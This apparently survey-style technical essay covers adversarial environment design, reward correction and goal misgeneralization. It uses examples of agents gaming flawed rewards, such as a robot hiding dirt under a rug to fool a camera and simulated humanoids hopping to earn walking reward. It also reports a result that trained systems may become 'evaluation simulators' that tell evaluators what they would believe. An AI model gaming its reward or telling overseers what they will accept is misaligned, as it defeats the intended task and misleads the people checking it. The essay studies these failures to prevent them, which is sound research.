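The most direct way to check a regret estimator is to shrink the environment until a solver works, calculate the current policy's true regret in a few hundred levels, and compare the resulting ranking with the estimator's. Because the adversary trains mostly on the levels at the top, the designer should measure more than the overall correlation and also count how many of the levels with the highest true regret are near the top of the estimated ranking.

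When the best return can't be computed exactly, any successful run gives a lower bound on it. If a simple script or a human player reaches the cheese in 40 moves and the mouse never does, the mouse's regret is at least the return from that run. Recording that return as R_max also makes it possible to estimate regret without waiting for the mouse to reach the cheese by accident.

Success rates in the buffer are easy to check. If the agent solves nearly all the stored levels, as in the buffers that Rutherford and colleagues examined, the score probably isn't tracking regret. If it solves none of them, the adversary may be collecting unsolvable levels. A designer can sample levels with no recorded success and train a fresh agent on each one alone. An agent trained in a single maze gets no reward for going to an empty corner, so it is less likely to share the proxy than an antagonist trained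 on the usual levels. If it finds the cheese, the estimator has wrongly treated a solvable maze as unsolvable.

Finally, the designer can test the estimate on a known failure. In a small copy of the task, the designer could train a mouse with the cheese always in the corner, add a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere to the stream of candidates, and count how many of those mazes enter the buffer and how many episodes each one needs first. Repeating the test with an exact solver distinguishes errors in the estimate from failures in the search.

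## Getting a correct reward in the environments the adversary finds

Better searches and better regret estimates help only if the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this assumption to one in work on misleading correlations in supervised learning, which relies on correct labels for the rare examples that break the correlation. The assumption is hard to meet because the adversary looks for unusual levels, and designers have mostly checked the reward in ordinary ones.

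### A robot that hides the dirt

Suppose a robot is meant to put the dirt on a floor into a bin. A camera supplies the reward, which is 1 if the floor looks clean at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. In the table, measured regret uses the camera's reward, while true regret uses a reward of 1 for putting the dirt in the bin. The robot could have earned either reward in every level in the table.

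| | Camera reports a clean floor | Camera reports a dirty floor |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt in the bin | Measured regret 0, true regret 0 | Measured regret 1, true regret 0 |
| Dirt not in the bin | Measured regret 0, true regret 1 | Measured regret 1, true regret 1 |

A robot that always covers the dirt with a rug ends up in the bottom-left cell in every level. Its measured regret is 0 in all of them, so a regret-maximizing adversary does not favor the levels where the robot fails. Even searching every possible level would not reveal the failure. The minimax regret guarantee still holds, but only for the camera's reward, which depends on whether the floor looks clean.

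The top-right cell causes a different problem. Suppose a dark stain looks like dirt to the camera, so an honest robot gets no reward even after putting all the dirt in the bin. It could have earned the reward by covering the stain with a rug, so its measured regret is 1. If one level in 10,000 has such a stain, the error changes the average return under domain randomization by at most 0.0001. But once the robot has mastered the other levels, the stained ones have the highest measured regret, so the adversary will choose them repeatedly and train an honest robot to cover things with rugs.

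*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) builds a small version of this task in a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can cover dirt with a rug, or vacuum it up and carry it to the bin one unit at a time. The proxy reward counts the cells that are empty or covered, so it starts at 20 points and can reach at most 24. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

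Over 20 random layouts, a hand-coded policy that covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward. An honest policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6. If an adversary measured regret with the proxy, the two policies would differ by only 0.1 on average, and the honest policy would score lower.

Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy in one fixed layout. It scored 23 on the proxy but delivered no dirt. To fix this, Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and filled half of each training batch with demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent also scored 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

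In this gridworld, the number of cells cleared always equals deliveries plus penalties, so the penalty measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. The new agent, for example, cleared three cells, delivered two units and was still carrying the third when time ran out. But Osei had to name both tricks to write the penalty, and adversarial search is appealing because it can find failures nobody has named.

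A learner may also pursue the reward signal itself instead of the intended outcome, and no search for training levels can rule this out. Both goals lead to the same behaviour where the sensor is right, and training rewards the signal-seeker where the sensor is wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for systems trained to answer questions, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The first result shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and it applies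 to methods that judge only behaviour. The researchers suggest trying feedback based on a system's internal workings.

### Reading the outcome from the simulator

In a simulation, the simulator stores where the dirt is, so the designer can reward deliveries directly, without using the camera. The cheese-maze experiments calculate the reward this way, from the positions of the mouse and the cheese. This takes almost no work per level, but the designer still has to turn facts about the simulated world into a formula, and the formula can be wrong.

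*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses simulated robots to compare systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the function. Each simulator comes with a reference reward, and two of the researchers watched recordings to check whether high scores meant good behaviour.

In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check that this wasn't just a result of how the policies were trained, researchers wrote two simple scripts, which earned similar rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking in place.

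In Assistax, which simulates care robots, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward for the patient's preferences. The simulator therefore had the information needed to detect the problem, but the reference reward didn't use it enough.

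Ground truth also becomes harder to define as the level space grows. If a language model invents new worlds, as in DiCode, someone has to define success in each one.

### Asking people to judge the levels

A person who watched the robot put a rug over the dirt would know that it hadn't cleaned the floor. A designer could therefore show people recordings from the levels the adversary finds and correct the reward where their judgments disagree with it. The adversary reduces the number of recordings people need to watch, but it will leave out the levels where the robot fools the camera, because measured regret there is 0. So people should also check a sample of the levels where the robot appears to perform perfectly.

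Levels where the learner scores higher than a competent person or a trusted script are especially worth inspecting. This comparison would have caught the circling boat in CoastRunners, but it would be much less useful in Osei's gridworld, where the exploiter beat the honest policy by only 0.1 points.

Human raters also miss things. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like press buttons, but at only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The researchers think this is because success on those two benchmarks often depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force or forward speed, though the scores themselves could also be wrong. The two raters agreed fairly well about completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less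 about whether the behaviour was natural, at 0.54. These figures are rough, since both raters belonged to the research team.

Automated judges are cheaper, but they can have the same problem. The team scored recordings with a model that interprets images, and it scored some in which the camera angle hid the outcome. They discovered this only when people inspected the recordings. They recommend giving such a judge the measurements it needs, such as the robot's speed if the task is about speed.

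Feedback can repair an existing reward instead of replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this in a pandemic simulation where the stated reward penalized critical cases 20 times too lightly. The repair method needed less data than learning a reward from scratch.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the intended reward rather than as its definition. The designer chose that reward with certain environments in mind, so it provides little evidence about the intended reward in situations those environments didn't contain.

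In their method, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how much grass the robot crosses. Let w be the weights the designer intends, w̃ the weights the designer writes down, and M the training environment. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in M:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given the w̃ the designer wrote. If two sets of intended weights would lead to the same behaviour in M, the stated reward can't be used to tell them apart.

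The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has only dirt, grass and the target, while the test map also has lava, which the designer forgot. With invented numbers, suppose the direct path across the lava is worth 1 if lava is harmless and −9 if it isn't, and a detour is worth 0.8 either way. The training map doesn't show whether lava is harmful, so the robot considers both possibilities. It plans for the worst plausible reward and takes the detour, since 0.8 is better than −9.

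A second test imitates reward hacking. Two sensors agree about every type of terrain in training, but in the test map one sensor reads some cells as grass while the other reads them as the target. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may go to those cells. The robot using inverse reward design considers rewards based on either sensor and goes to a target that both detect.

In these simple cases the method reliably avoided the problem cells. The researchers then removed the lava feature and gave the robot only 50 numbers describing each cell. The method did nearly as well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers, but much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

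This caution would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold if the training map had none. The method must solve many planning problems to infer the reward, and it can't be expected to work unless some weighted sum of the features comes close to the intended reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach by training a policy against a set of rewards that all correlate sufficiently with the true one. An adversary could use such a set by scoring each level by the policy's highest regret under any reward in the set. If the set included both "the floor looks clean" and "the dirt is in the bin", the robot with the rug would no longer have zero regret everywhere. But this works only if the set contains a reward that penalizes the trick. A very broad set could also fill training with levels where the policy has high regret only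 under rewards nobody intended.

### Searching for flaws in the reward

A designer can also use a search to test the reward itself. In the method of He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the designer writes a reward for a few environments, and an algorithm uses inverse reward design to estimate which intended rewards are plausible. It then looks for the environment where the designer's next answer should be most informative, shows it to the designer and asks for a revised reward. The score for a candidate environment M is:

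information gain = uncertainty about w now − expected uncertainty about w after the designer's answer in M

Suppose the intended reward is equally likely to be "the floor looks clean" or "the dirt is in the bin", which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the bin is the only place to put dirt, both rewards favour the same behaviour, so the designer's answer provides no information. Adding a rug lets the robot hide dirt, and a clear answer from the designer then provides the full bit. The robot that hides dirt has zero measured regret in both rooms, but this search would pick the room with the rug.

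He and Dragan tested the method in a simplified driving task, where a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward has six parts, including speed, lane position and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, whose true reward was known, their search led to lower regret in unseen environments than random selection or a rule that picked the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful roads looked easy, including a nearly empty one with just two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

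They also ran a study in which 14 robotics experts from their own institution each revised rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and driving off the track, and rewards designed with their search led to the fewest violations on average. The search also found near-collisions, which didn't count as any of the seven violations but which the experts still rated as bad driving.

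The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Each round involves planning a route for every plausible reward in every candidate environment, so 1,000 rewards and 100 environments would mean 100,000 planning problems. He and Dragan say that running reinforcement learning for each one would be intractable. The search is also not guaranteed to find a flaw, and it can find only flaws that appear in the environments available to it.

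*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's work easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment and combining these into an estimate of the intended reward. Designers also have this option in He and Dragan's work, so they don't have to find one formula that works everywhere.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, go further and have the robot name what it is unsure about. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a policy did or didn't optimize that feature. It then says that it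 is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that take this distance into account.

In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. But the method assumes a list of relevant features, so the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

### Asking an expert in unfamiliar situations

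If the reward can't be corrected in advance, the agent can hand control to an expert when something looks unfamiliar. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs some outside guidance because it can't guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes with a limited number of questions. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiply the payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe per round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. In the related paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. In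 that paper's model of catastrophe, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes a reward, so it can be misled by a faulty mentor but not by a faulty reward sensor.

The practical difficulty is recognizing which situations are unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the CoinRun experiment but let the agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked whenever it was too uncertain about which action to take. Asking for help always did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

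The team next used a program that detects unusual observations. This worked better, especially when the program analysed the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments did about as well, and significantly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random questions help because some come early in a level, before the agent has passed the coin.

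Two controllers were trained directly on the levels with misplaced coins to see how much better an agent could do. This wouldn't normally be possible before deployment. A controller that saw the screen asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A controller that saw only the original agent's internal features asked in 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the original agent's features didn't represent the coin at all.

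Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found similar difficulties on a larger scale. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than 3. Asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, a controller trained on the test levels did substantially better than the best practical method.

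*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained language-model agents to ask for help more appropriately, and training on database tasks also improved their questions in software tasks. In CoinRun, an adversary that moved the coin during training might also help the agent learn when to ask. The reward would then depend on the coin's position, so the network would be more likely to represent the coin, and the agent could more easily notice when something about it was unusual.

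## Checking whether the learner now pursues the intended goal

A designer with a correct reward and a working search still has to check that training changed the learner's goal. Most experiments with adversarially chosen levels measured only skill, so they can't show whether it did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the one direct test. They built three games, each with a known proxy goal, made the levels that expose the proxy as rare as 1 in 100,000, and then checked what the trained learners pursued.

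### Three games with known proxies

| Game | Rewarded outcome | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

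All three games use the same maze size and 128-move limit. When the cheese and the dish are apart, the mouse has to choose between them, because touching either ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, it can open at most three chests in either kind of level.

For each game, the team wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing levels. Each new level came from the distinguishing generator with probability α, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. The team compared domain randomization with two adversarial methods, robust level replay and ACCEL. They tested each adversarial method separately with exact regret from a solver and with the max-latest estimate, which subtracts the mouse's current average return from the best it has achieved in the level.

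Every method updated the policy on the same number of moves, 200 million in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The team then tested each mouse for 512 moves in each of 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Some of these mazes are unsolvable, so even a perfect mouse would average about 0.9 in the corner game. The scores of the mice trained at α = 1 serve as a practical upper limit.

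### Telling a proxy from a lack of skill

A mouse that scores badly when the cheese is away from the corner may have the wrong goal, or it may be unable to find its way to the cheese. Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to be capable both in training and in the new situations. A low score on distinguishing levels doesn't show that the agent is capable in either setting.

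Abdel Sadek's team therefore also measured the return on ordinary levels and the *proxy return* on distinguishing levels, which is what the mouse would have earned if the designer had rewarded the proxy. They calculated the proxy return only for testing. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern in the corner game.

| Return, ordinary levels | Return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
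|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The mouse seeks the cheese |
| High | Low | High | The mouse seeks the corner |
| High | Low | Low | The mouse is lost, or pursues a proxy nobody measured |
| High | High | High | The mouse visits the corner, then fetches the cheese |
| Low | Low | Low | The mouse never learned the game |

The fourth pattern is possible because, with the team's discount factor of 0.999, a 20-move detour through the corner reduces the return by only about 2 percent. It can't occur in the dish game, because reaching the dish ends the episode.

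In both cheese games, all the mice did well on ordinary levels, whatever the method or value of α. Where their return on distinguishing levels was low, their proxy return was high. These mice could still get through mazes, but they were using that skill to reach the corner or the dish.

Keys and Chests has no equally clear proxy reward, so the team counted how many keys the mouse carried on average. Carrying more than three is pointless when there are only three chests. A high key count is weaker evidence than a trip to an empty corner, since a mouse wandering through a maze with 10 keys will pick some up by accident.

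Testing on ordinary levels can also reveal gaps in training. Mice trained at α = 1 in Keys and Chests had never seen a level with few keys and many chests, and they did badly on such levels. A mouse that an adversary trained almost entirely on distinguishing levels might likewise do badly on ordinary ones, and a designer who tested only distinguishing levels would miss this.

Average return can still be misleading. At one stage of training, the mice that Elliott and colleagues trained without inner walls headed for the corner and passed through the cheese whenever it lay on a shortest path. When the mouse and cheese are both placed at random, this happens about 29 percent of the time. Such a mouse would earn a return of nearly 0.29 without ever going out of its way for cheese, and a designer might mistake this for partial success. The researchers avoided this mistake by comparing the mouse's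 move probabilities in all 14,520 possible states with those of several idealized policies, which is practical only in a very small game.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Domain randomization needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner, and Keys and Chests was about as hard for it. It needed only 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish.

The adversarial methods usually needed fewer. In the corner game, 1 percent was enough for all four, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best, preventing the failure in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. Outside the keys game, where ACCEL had problems, level replay with estimated regret was the least robust adversarial method.

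Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in both cheese games the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would. But they chose fewer of these levels as α fell, and most methods eventually failed, so these adversaries were much less effective than the ideal adversary in the minimax regret theorem.

### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. It succeeded with exact regret and the same edits and buffer size, so the poor result came from the regret estimate.

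Max-latest depends on lucky successes, which are rarer in this game's distinguishing levels because those levels have only three chests. In an ordinary level with 10 chests, a mouse carrying a key has a fair chance of bumping into one.

Suppose the best route in a distinguishing level opens the chests on moves 20, 35 and 50, for a return of about 2.90. A mouse that collects all the keys first might open them on moves 90, 105 and 120, for a return of about 2.70, so its true regret is 0.20. If it has time to open only one chest, on move 120, its regret rises to about 2.0. But if the mouse takes the same route every time, its best return equals its average return, so estimating regret as the difference between them gives 0 in both cases.

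In an ordinary level, by contrast, the mouse might open three chests in half its attempts and two in the rest. The level's estimated regret is roughly 0.5, so it ranks higher, even though practising it doesn't discourage hoarding keys.

The length of each visit may have made this worse. The mouse plays a new level for 128 moves, which is also the maximum length of an episode. If it runs out of time before opening all the chests, it completes only one episode, so its best score equals its average and the estimate is 0. The levels where hoarding does the most damage would then appear to have no training value on a first visit.

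Editing compounds the error because ACCEL makes edited copies of high-scoring levels. If ordinary levels score well, the buffer fills with variations on them, and the mouse may see fewer distinguishing levels than it would under random sampling. Level replay with the same estimate also failed to favour distinguishing levels, but the team thinks ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse.

The newer regret score in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* helped ACCEL in mazes that required a key, so it is an obvious candidate for this game. But those tests measured skill, and a skilful mouse may still hoard keys instead of pursuing the intended goal.

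Keys and Chests is the most complicated of the three games, but most real tasks are more complicated still, and few have an exact solver. The results with estimated regret are therefore a better guide to what a designer can expect than ACCEL's nearly perfect results with the solver.

### How many distinguishing levels reach the adversary

An adversary can't replay a level it has never met. The paper's settings allow a rough count of how many distinguishing levels turned up during a run of either cheese game:

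1. Each training round uses 256 copies of the game for 128 moves each, or 32,768 moves. A run of 200 million training moves therefore has about 6,100 rounds.
2. Level replay has on average two scoring rounds for each training round, and each scoring round tries 256 new levels. That gives 6,100 × 2 × 256, or about 3.1 million new levels.
3. At α = 0.0001, about 310 of them come from the distinguishing generator.

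ACCEL has only one round of new levels per training round, so it encounters half as many new levels. Domain randomization encounters the same number as ACCEL but trains on each level once and then discards it.

| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Met by domain randomization or ACCEL | Met by level replay | Level replay's total as a share of its buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15,600 | 31,300 | More than fills it |
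| 0.001 | 1,560 | 3,130 | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 156 | 313 | 7.6% |
| 0.00001 | 16 | 31 | 0.8% |

The buffer holds 4,096 levels. If level replay kept all 313 distinguishing levels at α = 0.0001, their share of the buffer would be about 760 times their share of the generated levels.

This is an upper limit. It assumes that the 200 million moves include only those used for training, as the paper indicates, and that every distinguishing level scores highly enough to stay. But about 7 percent of the corner mazes are unsolvable. The levels also appear throughout the run, so only half have appeared by the midpoint, and a level falls in the ranking once the mouse has mastered it.

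The regret estimate can reduce the supply much further. If a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by chance in 2 percent of first visits, max-latest would flag only about 6 of the 313. It would flag more early in training, while the mouse still moves fairly randomly.

However, distinguishing levels can dominate training even when they make up a tiny part of the buffer, because the team set the replay rule to strongly favour the top of the ranking. With their settings (β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1) in the rule given earlier, the level with the highest regret has about a 90 percent chance of being picked next.

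At α = 0.00001, ACCEL would have encountered only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run, yet with exact regret it still prevented the failure. It could make many variants of each maze, but its edits never moved the cheese. So in the corner game, the mouse probably trained with the cheese in at most about 16 places outside the corner, and it learned to find the cheese in many others.

This fits the experiment that confined the cheese to a small square around the corner, where some mice trained against an adversary also learned to find cheese anywhere.

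### Letting the adversary move the cheese

ACCEL made 12 small changes to each maze it copied. The team tried three other sets of edits besides the one that left the cheese in place, and the results depended heavily on which set ACCEL used.

One version of the editing procedure ended by placing the cheese at random with probability α and in the corner otherwise. At α = 0.0001, this puts the cheese back in the corner in nearly all copies of a maze that distinguishes the two goals, so editing no longer makes more of these useful mazes. This version did worse than the original. A milder version gave each of the 12 edits a 1-in-12 chance of moving the cheese in this way, which leaves the cheese where it was in about 35 percent of copies. Its results were between those of the other two versions.

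In the last version, the final edit always moved the cheese to a random square. This version worked even when α was 0, with either exact or estimated regret.

That success came under favorable conditions. ACCEL edits about 1.6 million levels in a run, and in this version almost all of the corner mazes it edits have the cheese outside the corner. The corresponding edit in Keys and Chests makes either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. A designer who thought of that edit would already suspect that the ratio of keys to chests mattered.

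A designer who does not suspect a particular proxy could let the edits occasionally change each adjustable feature. If a level had 100 adjustable features and ACCEL changed one at random in each copy, it would change each feature about 15,600 times in a run. If changing one feature is enough to expose the proxy, these edits would produce as many distinguishing levels as ACCEL gets from random sampling at α = 0.01. The number falls quickly if two or more features have to change together.

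### Longer training and a more conspicuous dish

The adversarial methods had the advantage of using more computing time than domain randomization. For every training round, they played about two more rounds just to score levels, so a run simulated about 600 million moves in total instead of 200 million. In the cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

Longer training helped domain randomization in the dish game at α = 0.001, but not much at smaller values of α. At those values, mice trained with domain randomization for 1,500 million moves still did worse than mice trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million. Extra simulation therefore doesn't explain the adversarial methods' advantage, at least in this game.

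These results would make sense if the outcome depended on how many moves the mouse made in distinguishing levels. At α = 0.01, a run of 200 million moves includes 2 million in such levels, which was enough. At α = 0.001, a run of 1,500 million moves includes 1.5 million, which is close to that number. At α = 0.0001, a run of the same length includes only 150,000, and reaching 2 million would take 20 billion moves, or about 67 hours at the same speed. This is only a rule of thumb, because the mouse spends the rest of each run practising the proxy in ordinary levels.

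The amount needed also depends on how the mouse sees the maze. In the main experiments, six grids showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. Compared with using one grid for each object, the extra grids hurt domain randomization, but the adversarial methods did about as well, and their adversaries picked distinguishing levels at nearly the same rate. The researchers suggest that extra grids may affect how the mouse responds to a distinguishing level without making it harder for the adversary to find one. This is encouraging because a designer usually can't tell in advance which features a network will learn most easily.

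### Squares where the mouse still fails

An average over 256 levels can hide a consistent failure. The team ran the test with cheese on 122 different squares, and heatmaps of the results show particular squares where a mouse failed to collect it.

One such square out of 122 lowers the average return by less than 1 percent, which the main test would probably not detect. But minimax regret depends on the worst level, and the mouse's regret is close to 1 in a maze with the cheese on that square.

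A designer could run the same kind of sweep by fixing a level and changing one feature at a time through its whole range, preferably with several layouts and several training runs. The team's heatmaps don't show whether a blind spot came from the training method or from chance, because they cover one layout and the first of eight runs for each setup.

### When nobody knows the proxy

Because the researchers chose the proxies themselves, they could write a generator that exposed each one and measure the proxy return. The adversary never used the proxy reward, but the test levels came from the same generator as the rare distinguishing levels in training. If a mouse had learned a different proxy that worked in all of those levels, it would have passed the test.

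Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks are full of proxies, it may be very hard to predict which objectives a trained system will have. A designer who hasn't identified a proxy can't calculate the agent's proxy return. The designer can still see that the agent is competent in familiar levels and fails in new ones, but can't easily tell whether it has learned the wrong goal or is confused.

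Brown and Young measured agents' goals without assuming a particular proxy. They placed two objects in a maze, ran each agent 100 times, and recorded which object it reached first, or a timeout if it reached neither. Frequent timeouts suggest a lack of skill, while a steady preference for the wrong object suggests a wrong goal. The objects included a colour and two shapes that were absent from every agent's training. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which might help a designer decide what to test first. Both tools require a list of features that could matter, and neither study of the agents involved an adversary.

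The three grid worlds also leave out hidden information and faulty rewards, two of the main difficulties a larger system would face. An adversary that works in these grid worlds might still mostly generate environments with hidden goals or broken sensors when used on a larger system.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the adversary experiments. The closest successor, by Elliott and colleagues, shares an author with the original and uses the same network design. Its mice go through a corner-seeking stage, which supports the original account of how the proxy arises, but the experiment had no adversary, so it can't show whether the remedy works.

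A replication would take little compute. Training all five methods on the corner game at one value of α, with three runs each, would take about 18 hours on the type of graphics processor the team used. The public code library *jaxgmg* includes all three games and others, such as Lava Land and Monster World, where researchers could try different proxies. The library is still unfinished, and its documentation lists training code only for Cheese in the Corner.

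## Keeping pace with a learner that forms new proxies

Each of those three games had one proxy, which the researchers chose in advance. In a less controlled task, a learner may replace one proxy with another, and the adversary then has to search again. The adversary keeps pace only if its levels rule out proxies faster than training produces them.

### Reaching an equilibrium and reaching it in time

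The guarantees for regret-based training describe its end point, such as the equilibrium in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They don't limit the number of training steps needed to reach it, so they would hold even if training took too long to be practical.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show how slow the double oracle algorithm can be. Each player keeps a list of strategies. The algorithm solves the game restricted to those lists, then adds to each player's list a best response to the other player's strategy in that solution.

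In one of their games, both players name a whole number below 2^k. The player with the larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest number allowed. If the largest number on the lists is M, the best response is never more than M + 1, so the largest number rises by at most 1 each round. From a random start, the algorithm needs on the order of 2^k rounds, which is about a thousand for k = 10 and a billion for k = 30.

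A learner whose proxies each improved slightly on the last could lead an adversary through a similar sequence. Zhang and Sandholm note that the algorithm is usually much faster in practice, taking tens or hundreds of rounds even in very large games.

### Going round in circles

Training may also never settle. Suppose a mouse has learned two proxies, the corner and the dish, and exactly one of them leads to the cheese in each maze. Training could then go like this:

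1. The mouse heads for the corner, so the adversary supplies mazes with the cheese on a dish somewhere else.
2. The mouse learns to head for the dish.
3. The adversary switches to mazes with the cheese in the corner and the dish elsewhere.
4. The mouse goes back to heading for the corner.

This has the same structure as matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that a broad family of learning rules cycles in such games. These rules favour the options that have scored best so far, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players play every option with some probability, almost every run keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point.

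The players' average behaviour over the run approaches an equilibrium, but a designer normally deploys the final policy, which could come from any point in the cycle. The proof covers an idealized learner that updates continuously. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) finds similar cycles in games with hidden information, and makes learning converge by adding a reward term that depends on the player's own policy.

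The mouse can escape the cycle by learning to seek the cheese, which works in both kinds of maze. Training favours this only if both kinds appear close together. A level buffer helps, but replay methods can drop a maze once the mouse has mastered it. When the mouse has just switched from seeking the corner to seeking the dish, it has mastered the mazes that ruled out the corner, so the buffer may drop them. A designer could therefore reserve part of training for mazes that have left the buffer.

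### A proof of convergence and its conditions

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Nathan Monette and colleagues, provides the field's first convergence guarantee. The team notes that the original analysis of PAIRED treats the learner as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies. But real learners and adversaries are neural networks, and the team thinks PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium with them.

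Their adversary is simpler. It is a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed set. If x stands for the learner's network weights and s(x) lists its regret in each level, the game is:

min over x of max over y of [ y · s(x) + α H(y) ]

H(y) is the entropy of the level probabilities, which is highest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets how much it counts. Without this term, the adversary would put all its probability on the worst level and switch whenever another became slightly worse. The term gives the adversary exactly one best mixture of levels for each policy, and that mixture changes smoothly as the policy changes.

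The proof needs several conditions:

- The set of levels is finite and doesn't change, and every level keeps some minimum probability.
- The score is zero-sum with the learner's return, which is true of regret but not of learnability.
- The policy changes smoothly with its weights and gives every action some minimum probability.
- The adversary's learning rate is much higher than the learner's.

The last condition matters most for the race, because the theorem guarantees that the adversary keeps up partly by slowing the learner down.

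Under these conditions, training reaches an ε-stationary policy, one where the slope of the worst-case objective is below ε. The number of steps is of order:

Δℓ³ / (α²ε²) + ℓ³ / (αε⁴)

Here Δ is the initial distance from the optimum and ℓ limits how sharply the slope can change. One term in ℓ is α divided by the minimum probability of any level, so ℓ is at least α times the number of levels. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of levels, which makes it useless for a set of 10^50 mazes.

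A stationary policy is one that small changes to the network would barely improve, so it may still have the wrong goal. A mouse that always heads for the corner could be stationary if it stumbled on the cheese so rarely that the gradient was nearly zero. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during training is stationary, and that may not be the last one.

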